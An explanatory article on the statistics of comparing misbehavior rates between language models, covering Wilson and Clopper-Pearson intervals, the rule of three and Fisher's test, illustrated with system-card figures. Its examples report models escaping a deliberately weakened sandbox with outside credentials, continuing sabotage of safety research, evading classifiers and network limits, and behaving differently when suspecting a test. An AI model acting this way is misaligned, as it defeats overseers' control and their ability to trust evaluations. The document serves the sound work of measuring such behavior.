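# Statistical uncertainty in comparing misbehavior rates between two language models

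## What a misbehavior rate is and how two models are compared

Before AI developers release a new language model, they test it for unwanted behavior, such as deceiving users, sabotaging work or helping with a crime, and they usually publish the results beside those of earlier models. A misbehavior rate is the probability that a model shows one such defined behavior in a single test conversation or task. Comparing two models' rates is a statistical problem because developers can't observe these probabilities directly. They have to estimate them from a limited number of tests, in which the behavior may appear often, rarely or never.

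Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to be isolated. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, from another Anthropic model line.

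These percentages are much stronger evidence of a difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1, which are roughly 320 scenarios apart out of 1,800, than between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which are about four apart. A gap of four could easily arise by chance if Anthropic repeated the evaluation. To believe that either difference is real, a reader needs to know whether both models were tested on the same scenarios under the same settings, who or what decided that an escape had happened, and how much the percentages would change in a repeat.

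### Terms

A scenario is the situation in which a developer tests a model, such as a coding job where the model can access a password file. A run is one conversation or task attempt by the tested model in one scenario. Developers can run the same scenario many times and vary its wording. In an automated audit, a second AI model, the investigator, plays the user and the environment, writing its messages as the run proceeds. A judge, either an AI model or a person, reads the run and decides whether, or how badly, the tested model misbehaved. The developer reports the results in a system card, which it publishes with the model.

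The true rate is the share of runs that would show the behavior if the developer could keep testing forever with the same scenarios, settings and scoring rule. The estimate is the share in the runs the developer actually made. For rare behaviors the two can differ widely. A model with a true rate of 0.2% will misbehave twice on average in 1,000 independent runs, but there is about a one in seven chance that it won't misbehave at all, and about the same chance that it will misbehave four or more times. A developer who tested two identical models with this rate could find four incidents for one and none for the other.

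### How an automated audit produces its numbers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, makes a typical comparison between model generations. It reports that Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model the company tested. This claim rests on an automated audit.

Anthropic starts from a mostly handwritten list of about 1,600 scenario descriptions. Some involve attempts at misuse, some give the model an opportunity to misbehave on its own initiative, with high or low stakes, and some are routine work with a simulated user. Anthropic also included 163 scenarios that begin with real sessions. A screening pipeline had picked these sessions as good opportunities to subvert the company and its safety work.

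An investigator model then takes a scenario description and probes the tested model. It can set the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), write the user's messages, invent tools and their results, and write part of the tested model's side of the conversation. In some sessions the tools are real and run on isolated computers. The investigator can also rewind or start again, so one session, which Anthropic calls an investigation, may contain dozens of conversations. For Opus 5, Anthropic used two investigators, a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards and a Mythos model. It sampled each scenario twice, which gives about 3,200 investigations for each model compared.

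Next, the judge, Mythos 5, scores every transcript out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, including fraud, sycophancy, reckless use of tools and help with biological weapons. It omits a score only when a dimension could not apply, such as the model's response to planted text when the investigator planted none. Finally, Anthropic averages the scores on each dimension over all investigations and publishes each model's average with a 95% confidence interval. Each investigation therefore counts as one run for statistical purposes, however many conversations it contains.

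The judge scores every conversation on every behavior, so each average includes conversations where the behavior was unlikely to arise. For example, the judge rates a conversation about personal finance for harmful sexual content and nearly always finds none. Anthropic therefore warns in the card that the absolute scores partly reflect the mix of scenarios, are often difficult to interpret, and are mainly useful for comparing models.

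Suppose that only 100 of the 3,200 investigations offer any opportunity for a certain behavior. If the older model scores 7 in half of those and 1 in every other transcript, its average is 1.09. A successor that misbehaves half as often averages 1.05, so the published score falls by less than 0.05 points on a 10-point scale. Adding more scenarios that allow the behavior would raise both averages even if neither model changed.

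Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) gave a similar warning in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, when Anthropic ran its audit on OpenAI's models. They called their 250 starting prompts fairly arbitrary and said the absolute values were not meaningful, but that clear differences between models generally reflect perceptible differences in behavior. This is reasonable as long as all the models are tested with the same starting prompts. Even then, they do not receive the same messages, because the investigator adapts to each model's replies.

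The list of scenarios changes over time. A set of third-party notes, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, describes an earlier edition of the audit with about 1,150 scenarios, 2,300 sessions and roughly 30 dimensions. Scores from different system cards are therefore not directly comparable, and a fair comparison requires running the older model again on the current list.

Whether a new model looks better or worse also depends on which older model it is compared with. On overall misaligned behavior, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 and an improvement over Mythos 5, and both can be true.

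### Rates from counts, mean scores and flags

System cards mix three kinds of figure under words like "rate" and "less often", and each calls for different treatment.

A rate calculated from counts is the easiest kind to check, because anyone can use the counts to calculate its uncertainty. For the Opus 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model the beginning of a task in which it was already compromising AI safety research, and counted how often it actively continued. It did so in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.13%. One more incident would have raised the rate by half, to 0.20%.

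A mean severity score, like those in the audit, gives the reader much less information. Suppose 1,000 runs are scored from 1 to 10, where 1 means that the behavior is absent. If 999 runs score 1 and one scores 10, the mean is 1.009. If 991 runs score 1 and nine score 2, the mean is also 1.009. A model that did something extreme once can therefore have the same mean as a model that was slightly off nine times. For a behavior such as sabotage, a safety team most needs to know about the single extreme run, which the mean does not reveal.

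Developers can turn severity scores into a rate by setting a cutoff and reporting the share of runs at or above it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes such a figure from the Mythos 5.2 card. An AI investigator with access to readouts of the model's internal states examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored, from 1 to 10, how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's behavior. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. With a cutoff at 6, the two imaginary models above differ, with rates of 0.1% and zero. But the rate ignores a 5 and counts a 6 the same as a 10, so the size of a difference between two models can depend on the cutoff.

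The remaining kind of data is flags from actual use. Anthropic monitors its internal use of a new model, including some evaluation transcripts. For Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model), and judged the frequency about the same as for Mythos 5. Such figures have a realism that invented scenarios lack, but they are weak evidence for comparing models. Rates of 0.009% and 0.0009% are both below 0.01%, yet they differ tenfold. Monitoring software also misses some incidents, and people may give a newer, more capable model longer jobs with more opportunities to go wrong. Replaying recorded sessions with each model removes this difference in jobs, since both models start from the same situation. Some scenarios in the Opus 5 audit are partly similar, in that the investigator is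 asked to explore continuations of real sessions in which a model had acted recklessly.

### When two rates are comparable

A misbehavior rate, such as 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, depends on the evaluation as well as the model, as Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Changing the method of drawing out the behavior, the scoring rule, the assumed threat or the sampling plan changes the rate even when the model stays the same. For instance, a stricter judge that also flags borderline cases produces a higher rate. The sandbox figures come from an environment that Anthropic weakened on purpose and from tasks that mostly required an escape, so they do not estimate how often Mythos 5.2 leaves a sandbox in ordinary work.

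*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim that people make when comparing models. The paper is about the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful, but its reasoning applies to any misbehavior rate. It uses the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Saying that more patients survived on the new treatment describes the trial. Saying that the new treatment would also do better among patients outside the trial is an inference, which needs a statistical test. Saying that the new treatment is superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. Similarly, "fewer escapes in these 1,800 scenarios" is a description,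 "a lower escape rate" is an inference, and "a safer model" is an evaluation. Readers of a system card easily mistake the description for the evaluation.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two true rates being estimated. A drug trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each estimate measures the rate it is meant to measure.

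Conceptual coherence is easy to violate. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) on Meta's Llama 2. One method had a reported success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the first, the experimenters had drawn 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while for the second they had drawn only one response. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the responses more random.

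An apparent difference between model generations can also come entirely from how failures are counted. Suppose that two models each misbehave in one run out of 1,000. A developer who runs every scenario once will report a rate of about 0.1%, while one who runs every scenario ten times and counts it as failed if any run goes wrong will report about 1%.

A misbehavior rate can fail to measure misbehavior accurately because of flaws in the scenarios or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in a published set were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such a request raises a model's measured rate even though the model hasn't misbehaved. Judges also make mistakes, and if they make more on one model's responses than on another's, two equally safe models will receive different rates.

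A comparison may also be less valid if the models recognize that they are being tested. Help Net Security notes that Mythos 5.2 and its sister version Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic believes this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and the newer model suspects one more often, part of a measured improvement may not carry over to real use. Running the same scenarios more times would not reveal this.

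### Confidence interval, p-value and power

Suppose that a comparison meets both conditions. What remains is luck, and statisticians describe its effect with three main tools.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate. If the assumptions of the method used to compute it hold, then over many repeated studies a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, will contain the true rate. Treating the sandbox scenarios as 1,800 independent runs gives Mythos 5.2 an interval of about 2.4% to 4.0%. Opus 5.5's rate of 3.3% is well inside that interval, and Mythos 5.1's rate of 21% is far above it.

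The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models had the same true rate. People often misread it as the probability that the two models are equally safe. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. For Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, again assuming independent runs, the p-value is roughly three in four, so two models with the same true rate would usually differ by at least that much. For Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1, it is so close to zero that chance is not a plausible explanation, and any remaining doubt concerns the scenarios, the settings and the scoring.

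Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. It depends heavily on the number of incidents. If a developer halves the true rate of a dangerous behavior from 0.2% to 0.1% and tests the old and new models in 1,500 runs each, the expected counts are 3 and 1.5 incidents, and a standard test will nearly always miss the improvement. It would miss a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% just as often. A developer who reports "no significant increase" from such a test is describing the result accurately but has hardly any evidence that the new model is no worse.

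## Confidence intervals when misbehavior is rare

The interval of 2.4% to 4.0% for Mythos 5.2's sandbox escapes is based on about 56 incidents in 1,800 scenarios. With that many incidents, the choice of method barely matters, and the simplest formula gives 2.3% to 3.9%. But developers often see only one or two incidents of the most serious behaviors, or none. The simplest formula then fails badly, and even the better ones must be used with care.

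### The textbook interval

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run. Score a run 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average score over many runs is p. The squared distance of a score from p is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages out at p(1 − p). This is the variance of one run. The variances of independent runs add up, so the number of incidents in n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate:

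standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach first, also relies on the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the center. Nobody knows the true rate, so the Wald formula uses the estimate, p̂, in its place:

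p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

With 1 incident in 100 runs, the estimate is 1%, the standard error is 0.995 percentage points, and the interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, even though a rate can't be negative. With 0 incidents in 100 runs, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, even though 100 clean runs can't prove that the model never misbehaves.

Both failures come from using the estimate to calculate its own uncertainty. When a developer happens to see too few incidents, the estimate is too low and the standard error shrinks with it, so an interval that misses the true rate also tends to be narrow.

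Statisticians judge a method by its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true rate. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with a true rate of 0.1% and 600 runs, a 95% Wald interval has a coverage of 45.2%. About 55% of such studies record no incidents, and the interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

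Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the same formula on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100% and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

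The 92.5% coverage in these simulations overstates how well the Wald interval works when misbehavior is rare. Only about one in a hundred of the simulated models had a success rate below 1%, which makes sense for studying accuracy but not for studying sabotage. With 100 runs, the binomial formula gives a coverage of 63% for a true rate of 1%, and below 10% for a true rate of 0.1%.

More runs eventually solve the problem, but the number needed depends on the rate. A margin of error of four percentage points is reasonable for a rate of 40% but useless for a rate of 0.1%, so McGrath and Burke set the margin as a fraction of the rate. For a margin of e times the rate, the Wald formula requires n = 1.96²(1 − p) / (e²p) runs. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 40% of its value, or between 0.06% and 0.14%, takes about 24,000 runs. A margin of 50% still takes about 15,000. These runs should produce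 about 24 and 15 incidents respectively, and those counts are almost the same for any small rate. With that many incidents, the four methods that McGrath and Burke compared have similar coverage, so the choice of formula matters little once there are 15 or more independent incidents.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and beta intervals

The Wilson interval repairs the Wald interval by changing where the standard error comes from. Instead of using the estimate, it takes each candidate rate p in turn, calculates the standard error that a model with that rate would have, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Take 1 incident in 100 runs. If the true rate were 5%, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the observed 1% would be 1.8 standard errors away, so 5% stays in. If it were 6%, the observed rate would be 2.1 standard errors away, so 6% is out. Solving for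 the exact limits means solving a quadratic equation, which gives, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

When a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 trials, the interval is about 0.2% to 5.4%. Its center is 2.8%, well above the 1% estimate, and the interval cannot extend below zero.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the misbehavior rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of producing the observed number of incidents or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of producing that number or more. For 1 incident in 100 trials, the interval is about 0.025% to 5.4%. A model with a rate of 5.4% has a 2.5% chance of producing at most one incident, and a model with a rate of 0.025% has a 2.5% chance of producing at least one. For k incidents in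 n trials, software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% point of the beta distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

A Bayesian interval is calculated by starting with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the test, and updating it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, k incidents in n runs turn it into Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). With 1 incident in 100 runs, the middle 95% of this distribution is 0.2% to 5.4%. This range is called a credible interval and, unlike a confidence interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided that one accepts the prior. A popular alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. It produces Beta(½ + k, ½ + n − k), which gives an interval of 0.1% to 4.6% for the same results.

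| Method | 1 incident in 100 runs | 0 incidents in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.1% to 4.6% | 0.0005% to 2.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, because both had nearly the right coverage in their simulations, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval had an advantage in these simulations because its prior was the same uniform distribution from which they drew the true rates. When they drew the rates from other distributions, with averages of 17%, 50% and 83%, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the Wald interval, but these averages are all far higher than the rates of rare misbehavior.

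*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends Wilson or Jeffreys for small numbers of runs and Agresti-Coull for larger ones. Agresti-Coull adds roughly two incidents and two clean runs to the data and then applies the Wald formula. For 1 incident in 100 runs, it gives −0.4% to 6.0%, so the lower limit is again negative. When misbehavior is rare, it is better to choose the method by the number of incidents than by the number of runs.

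The two ends of an interval also support different claims. A developer uses the upper end to argue that a model's misbehavior rate is no higher than some value, and a critic uses the lower end to argue that it is no lower than another. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out that the Wilson interval's coverage looks better when both ends are assessed together than when each is assessed alone. Its weakness with rare events is at the lower end. If a model's true rate is 0.1%, 9.5% of 100-run tests will contain at least one incident, and the 95% Wilson interval from each of those tests will lie entirely above the true rate. This error rate is nearly four times the 2.5% expected at each end.

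Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when a release decision or a public accusation depends on one end of the interval, because its chance of missing the true rate at each end never exceeds 2.5%, whatever that rate is. Wilson is fine for error bars on a chart, where slightly wider intervals would be a nuisance. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found 2 incidents in 1,482 samples for Opus 5. If the samples are treated as independent, Clopper-Pearson gives an interval of 0.02% to 0.49% and Wilson gives 0.04% to 0.49%, but the upper end of a Wald interval would be only 0.32%.

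Bayesian intervals are most useful when the developer has real information to base the prior on, or when the result feeds into a further calculation, such as the expected number of incidents in a million conversations. The prior matters a lot when there are few incidents. After 100 clean runs, the average of the updated distribution is 0.98% with the uniform prior and 0.50% with the Jeffreys prior. The first average stays about twice the second however many clean runs the developer adds. This problem is familiar in medicine, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information to form the prior, partly because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions.

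This recommendation creates a problem when comparing model generations, because the most obvious information about a new model is its predecessor's record. Suppose the old model had 1,000 clean runs and the new one has had 100. If the developer starts from a uniform prior and counts the old runs as evidence about the new model, the 95% upper bound on the new model's rate falls from 2.9% to 0.27%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming the two models behave alike, which is what the comparison was meant to test.

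All these methods need the number of incidents and the number of runs. Kaur looked for both in nine public documents from frontier AI developers and found exact counts for only one result on a yes-or-no measure of harm.

### Zero incidents and the rule of three

When a test produces no incidents, only the upper end of the interval is in doubt. If a model's true rate is p, the probability of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

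(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) presented to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of operations with no complications. They stated it for samples of more than 30 patients.

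| Runs without an incident | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Exact 99% upper bound | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 4.50% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.52% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | 0.153% | 5% |

To rule out a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 runs with no misbehavior. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million such runs. At that scale, developers need methods that go beyond counting incidents.

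The bound of 2.95% for 100 clean runs is lower than the 3.6% in the earlier table because the earlier intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no incidents, the lower limit is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so a standard two-sided "95%" interval actually has 97.5% confidence, as the software company GraphPad explains in *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*. The uniform-prior interval has a worse problem. After 100 clean runs it starts at 0.03%, so it excludes a true rate of 0.01%, even though a model with that rate would pass such a test 99% of the time. With zero incidents, a Bayesian should start the interval at zero and leave out the whole 5% at the upper end.

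The rule of three can also lead to an unfair comparison when only one of the two models misbehaved in testing. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the same problem for choosing between medical treatments. Suppose the old model misbehaved once in 1,000 runs and the new one never did. A reader who compares the old model's estimate of 0.1% with the new model's upper bound of 0.3% will conclude that the new model is worse. The figure to compare with 0.3% is the old model's 95% upper bound, which is 0.47%. Even then, checking whether the two ranges overlap does not test whether the rates differ.

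Adding up the upper bounds for separate behaviors also gives a needlessly high bound on how often any of them occurs. If none of 30 behaviors appears in a set of 3,000 runs, each has an upper bound of 0.1%, and the bounds sum to 3%. But counting the runs that contain any of the 30 gives zero out of 3,000, so the upper bound for all of them together is 0.1%.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

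An upper bound leaves open how strongly a clean result favors one rate over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model has a higher, worrying rate divided by its probability if the model has a lower, acceptable one. For zero incidents in n runs, the ratio is:

((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))^n

Someone's odds on the higher rate after the test should equal their odds before the test, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test gave no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it gave strong evidence for the lower rate.

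AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that misbehaves at a rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of completing all of them without an incident, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so after a run with no incidents, someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should give the higher one a probability of 44%. Kaur uses a halving because it is the improvement that safety reports most often claim, but a larger improvement is hardly easier to detect. Even if the comparison were with a model that never misbehaves, the ratio would be 0.59 and the probability 37%.

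A clean result is much more informative about common misbehavior than about rare misbehavior. It takes 138 clean runs to halve the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate, and 458 to cut them tenfold. AdvBench has enough prompts for either. But the number of runs needed grows about tenfold each time the rates fall tenfold, so halving the odds takes 1,386 clean runs for 0.1% against 0.05%, and 13,862 for 0.01% against 0.005%.

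How small the ratio must be depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should approve the model only if the ratio is 0.01 or lower, which takes 915 clean runs if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds with a given number of runs. Even odds cannot be halved by 100,000 clean runs if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. For behaviors that rare, Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

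Kaur also compares a clean result with a single incident. In 520 runs, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one incident raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.30, so the incident is the stronger evidence. If the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and the lower rate is still half of it, the clean result is the stronger evidence. For example, a model with a 1% rate would misbehave about five times in 520 runs, so a single incident favors a rate of 0.5% by a factor of nearly 7, and a clean result favors it by a factor of nearly 14. Whatever the rates, a reproducible failure proves that the model is capable of the behavior, which a clean result cannot rule out.

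These calculations are simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and they assume that the runs are approximately independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and the resulting correlated runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Similarly, if a tester in an automated audit sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires starting again from scratch with a different operator or random seed. Anthropic also counts a whole investigation as one run.

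Adaptive testing can still be efficient if it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that elicits the misbehavior from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.11, which is about as informative as 4,400 prompts without misbehavior when distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. These success rates are invented, and measuring them for a real campaign would require testing it on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur found that developers often build such models but hardly ever report how often their tests succeed against them.

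### Severity scores that are mostly at the minimum

Average severity scores have the same problem as rates, because a model that seldom misbehaves gets the minimum score in nearly every run. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), people at Microsoft rated 1,250 responses by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity). Of these, 1,109 scored 0, 95 scored 1, 39 scored 2 and 7 scored 3. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, so the scores don't show how often these models produce harmful text in ordinary use.

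The average score is 194/1,250, or 0.155. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, here 0.477/√1,250 = 0.0135, so the normal-curve interval is 0.129 to 0.182. This interval is reasonable to trust because 141 responses scored above the minimum and the seven most severe contributed only 21 of the 194 points. But the average doesn't show how uncertain the rate of the worst outcome is. Those seven responses are 0.56% of the total, with a Wilson interval of 0.27% to 1.15%, so the highest plausible rate is about four times the lowest.

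The imaginary model from earlier, which scored 10 once in 1,000 runs and 1 in all the others, has an average score of 1.009. Its normal-curve interval is 0.991 to 1.027, which begins below the lowest possible score of 1. This is the Wald interval for 1 in 1,000, rescaled from 0–1 to 1–10.

Many researchers use the bootstrap for data that are far from normally distributed. They draw a new sample of 1,000 runs at random from the original 1,000, allowing the same run to appear more than once, and calculate its average. After repeating this thousands of times, they take the range of the middle 95% of the averages. For the imaginary model, the extreme run is missing from about 37% of the new samples, appears once in another 37% and appears more than three times in only 2%. The bootstrap interval is therefore 1.000 to 1.027.

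The bootstrap interval stays within the scale, but its upper end is far too low. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 1 incident in 1,000 is 0.56%, and if 0.56% of runs scored 10 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 1.050. The bootstrap resamples only the observed runs, so it cannot account for severe runs that were possible but didn't occur. Without the one extreme run, every new sample would contain only 1s and the interval would have zero width. If a model scores 10 in 0.1% of runs, 37% of 1,000-run tests will contain no such run.

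Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval, but the intervals still contained the true rate too rarely in small samples, and some collapsed to a single point on a 15-question mathematics competition. More resampling doesn't help, because it can't add information that the data lack. The bootstrap is a reasonable choice when dozens of independent runs score above the minimum, but it misleads when a few severe runs account for most of the total.

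In that situation it is safer to go back to counts. On a scale that starts at 0, the average equals the share of runs scoring at least 1, plus the share scoring at least 2, and so on up the scale. In the Microsoft data, 141 runs scored at least 1, 46 at least 2 and 7 at least 3, which adds up to the same 194 points. If a developer publishes the count at each level, readers can calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for whichever cutoff concerns them. Even when every run scores the minimum, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the average. On a scale from 1 to 10, at most 3/n of the runs can plausibly score above 1, each by at most 9 points, so the average is at most 1 + 27/n. For 1,000 runs that bound is 1.027, whereas the bootstrap would give exactly 1.

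## Testing whether two rates differ, and how many runs that takes

A separate interval for each model cannot settle whether their true rates differ. That takes a single calculation on both models' counts. Suppose that an older model misbehaved in 9 of 1,000 runs and its successor in 2 of 1,000. Statisticians arrange such results in a two-by-two table:

| | Misbehaved | Did not misbehave | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
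| Older model | 9 | 991 | 1,000 |
| Newer model | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

The observed rate fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, a drop of more than three quarters. The methods below assume that all 2,000 runs are independent. If both models ran the same scenarios, a paired test, which compares the models scenario by scenario, usually makes better use of the data.

### Fisher's exact test

The p-value depends on the true rate that the two models supposedly share, which nobody knows. Ronald Fisher got around this problem in the 1930s by taking the total number of incidents, here 11, as given. If the models behave alike, any 11 of the 2,000 runs are equally likely to be the ones that went wrong. The probability that exactly k of them belong to the newer model is then

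C(1000, k) × C(1000, 11 − k) / C(2000, 11)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The shared rate doesn't appear in the formula. Adding the probabilities for k = 0, 1 and 2 gives 3.2%. An equally large gap in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so one doubles this figure and gets a p-value of 0.065. A fall of more than three quarters therefore misses the conventional 5% threshold.

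Doubling is only one way to count both directions. R and SAS by default add up the probabilities of all tables that are no likelier than the observed one, as *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) explains. The two methods agree when both models have the same number of runs but can differ otherwise, and the default p-value can even contradict its own confidence interval. For 7 events in 262 trials against 30 in 494, the p-value is 0.04996, just under the 0.05 threshold, but the matching 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.177 to 1.014, which includes 1 (no difference). Fay and Hunsberger recommend intervals with the same error allowance at each end, and p-values to match, because people nearly always want to know which rate is higher.

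### Six incidents to none

When misbehavior is rare, the p-value from Fisher's formula is approximately what you would get by treating each incident as a coin toss. If two models have the same true rate and the same number of runs, each incident is equally likely to come from either model. With five incidents, the probability that they all come from the older model is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The probability that they all come from the same model is twice that, 1 in 16, so the p-value for 5 against 0 is about 0.06. For 6 against 0, it is 1 in 32, or about 0.03.

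When incidents are rare, the number of runs per model hardly changes the p-value for given incident counts. For 5 incidents against 0, Fisher's two-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.059 with 100 runs per model and 0.062 with 10,000. With five or fewer incidents in total, no split between the models is significant at the 0.05 level.

The same reasoning gives the smallest statistically significant gap when the model with the lower rate also misbehaved at least once. The last column uses the mid-p method, a less conservative version of Fisher's test.

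| Incidents for the model with fewer | Incidents the other model needs for p < 0.05 (Fisher) | Incidents it needs with mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 |

A reader can apply this table to a system card without a computer if the card gives counts and both models had the same number of runs. For example, Opus 5 had 2 incidents in the UK AI Security Institute's 1,482 samples. If a successor had none in the same number of samples, the p-value would be 0.5, so even the best possible result would not be a statistically significant improvement.

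If two models have the same incident rate and the older one made a tenth of all the runs, it should account for a tenth of the incidents. Opus 5 had two incidents in 1,482 samples. For its successor to be significantly better, the probability that both incidents would fall among Opus 5's samples by chance must be at most 2.5%. This requires those samples to be no more than 16% of the total, so the successor would need about 7,900 samples without an incident.

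### Less cautious tests

Fisher's test raises fewer false alarms than the 5% threshold suggests, because with few incidents the p-value can only move in jumps, such as from 0.06 to 0.03. If two models both have a true rate of 0.2% and each is run 1,000 times, they produce four incidents between them on average. They produce six or more, the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05, in only about 21% of comparisons. The test raises a false alarm in about 0.5% of comparisons, a tenth of the permitted rate. It also misses more real differences as a result.

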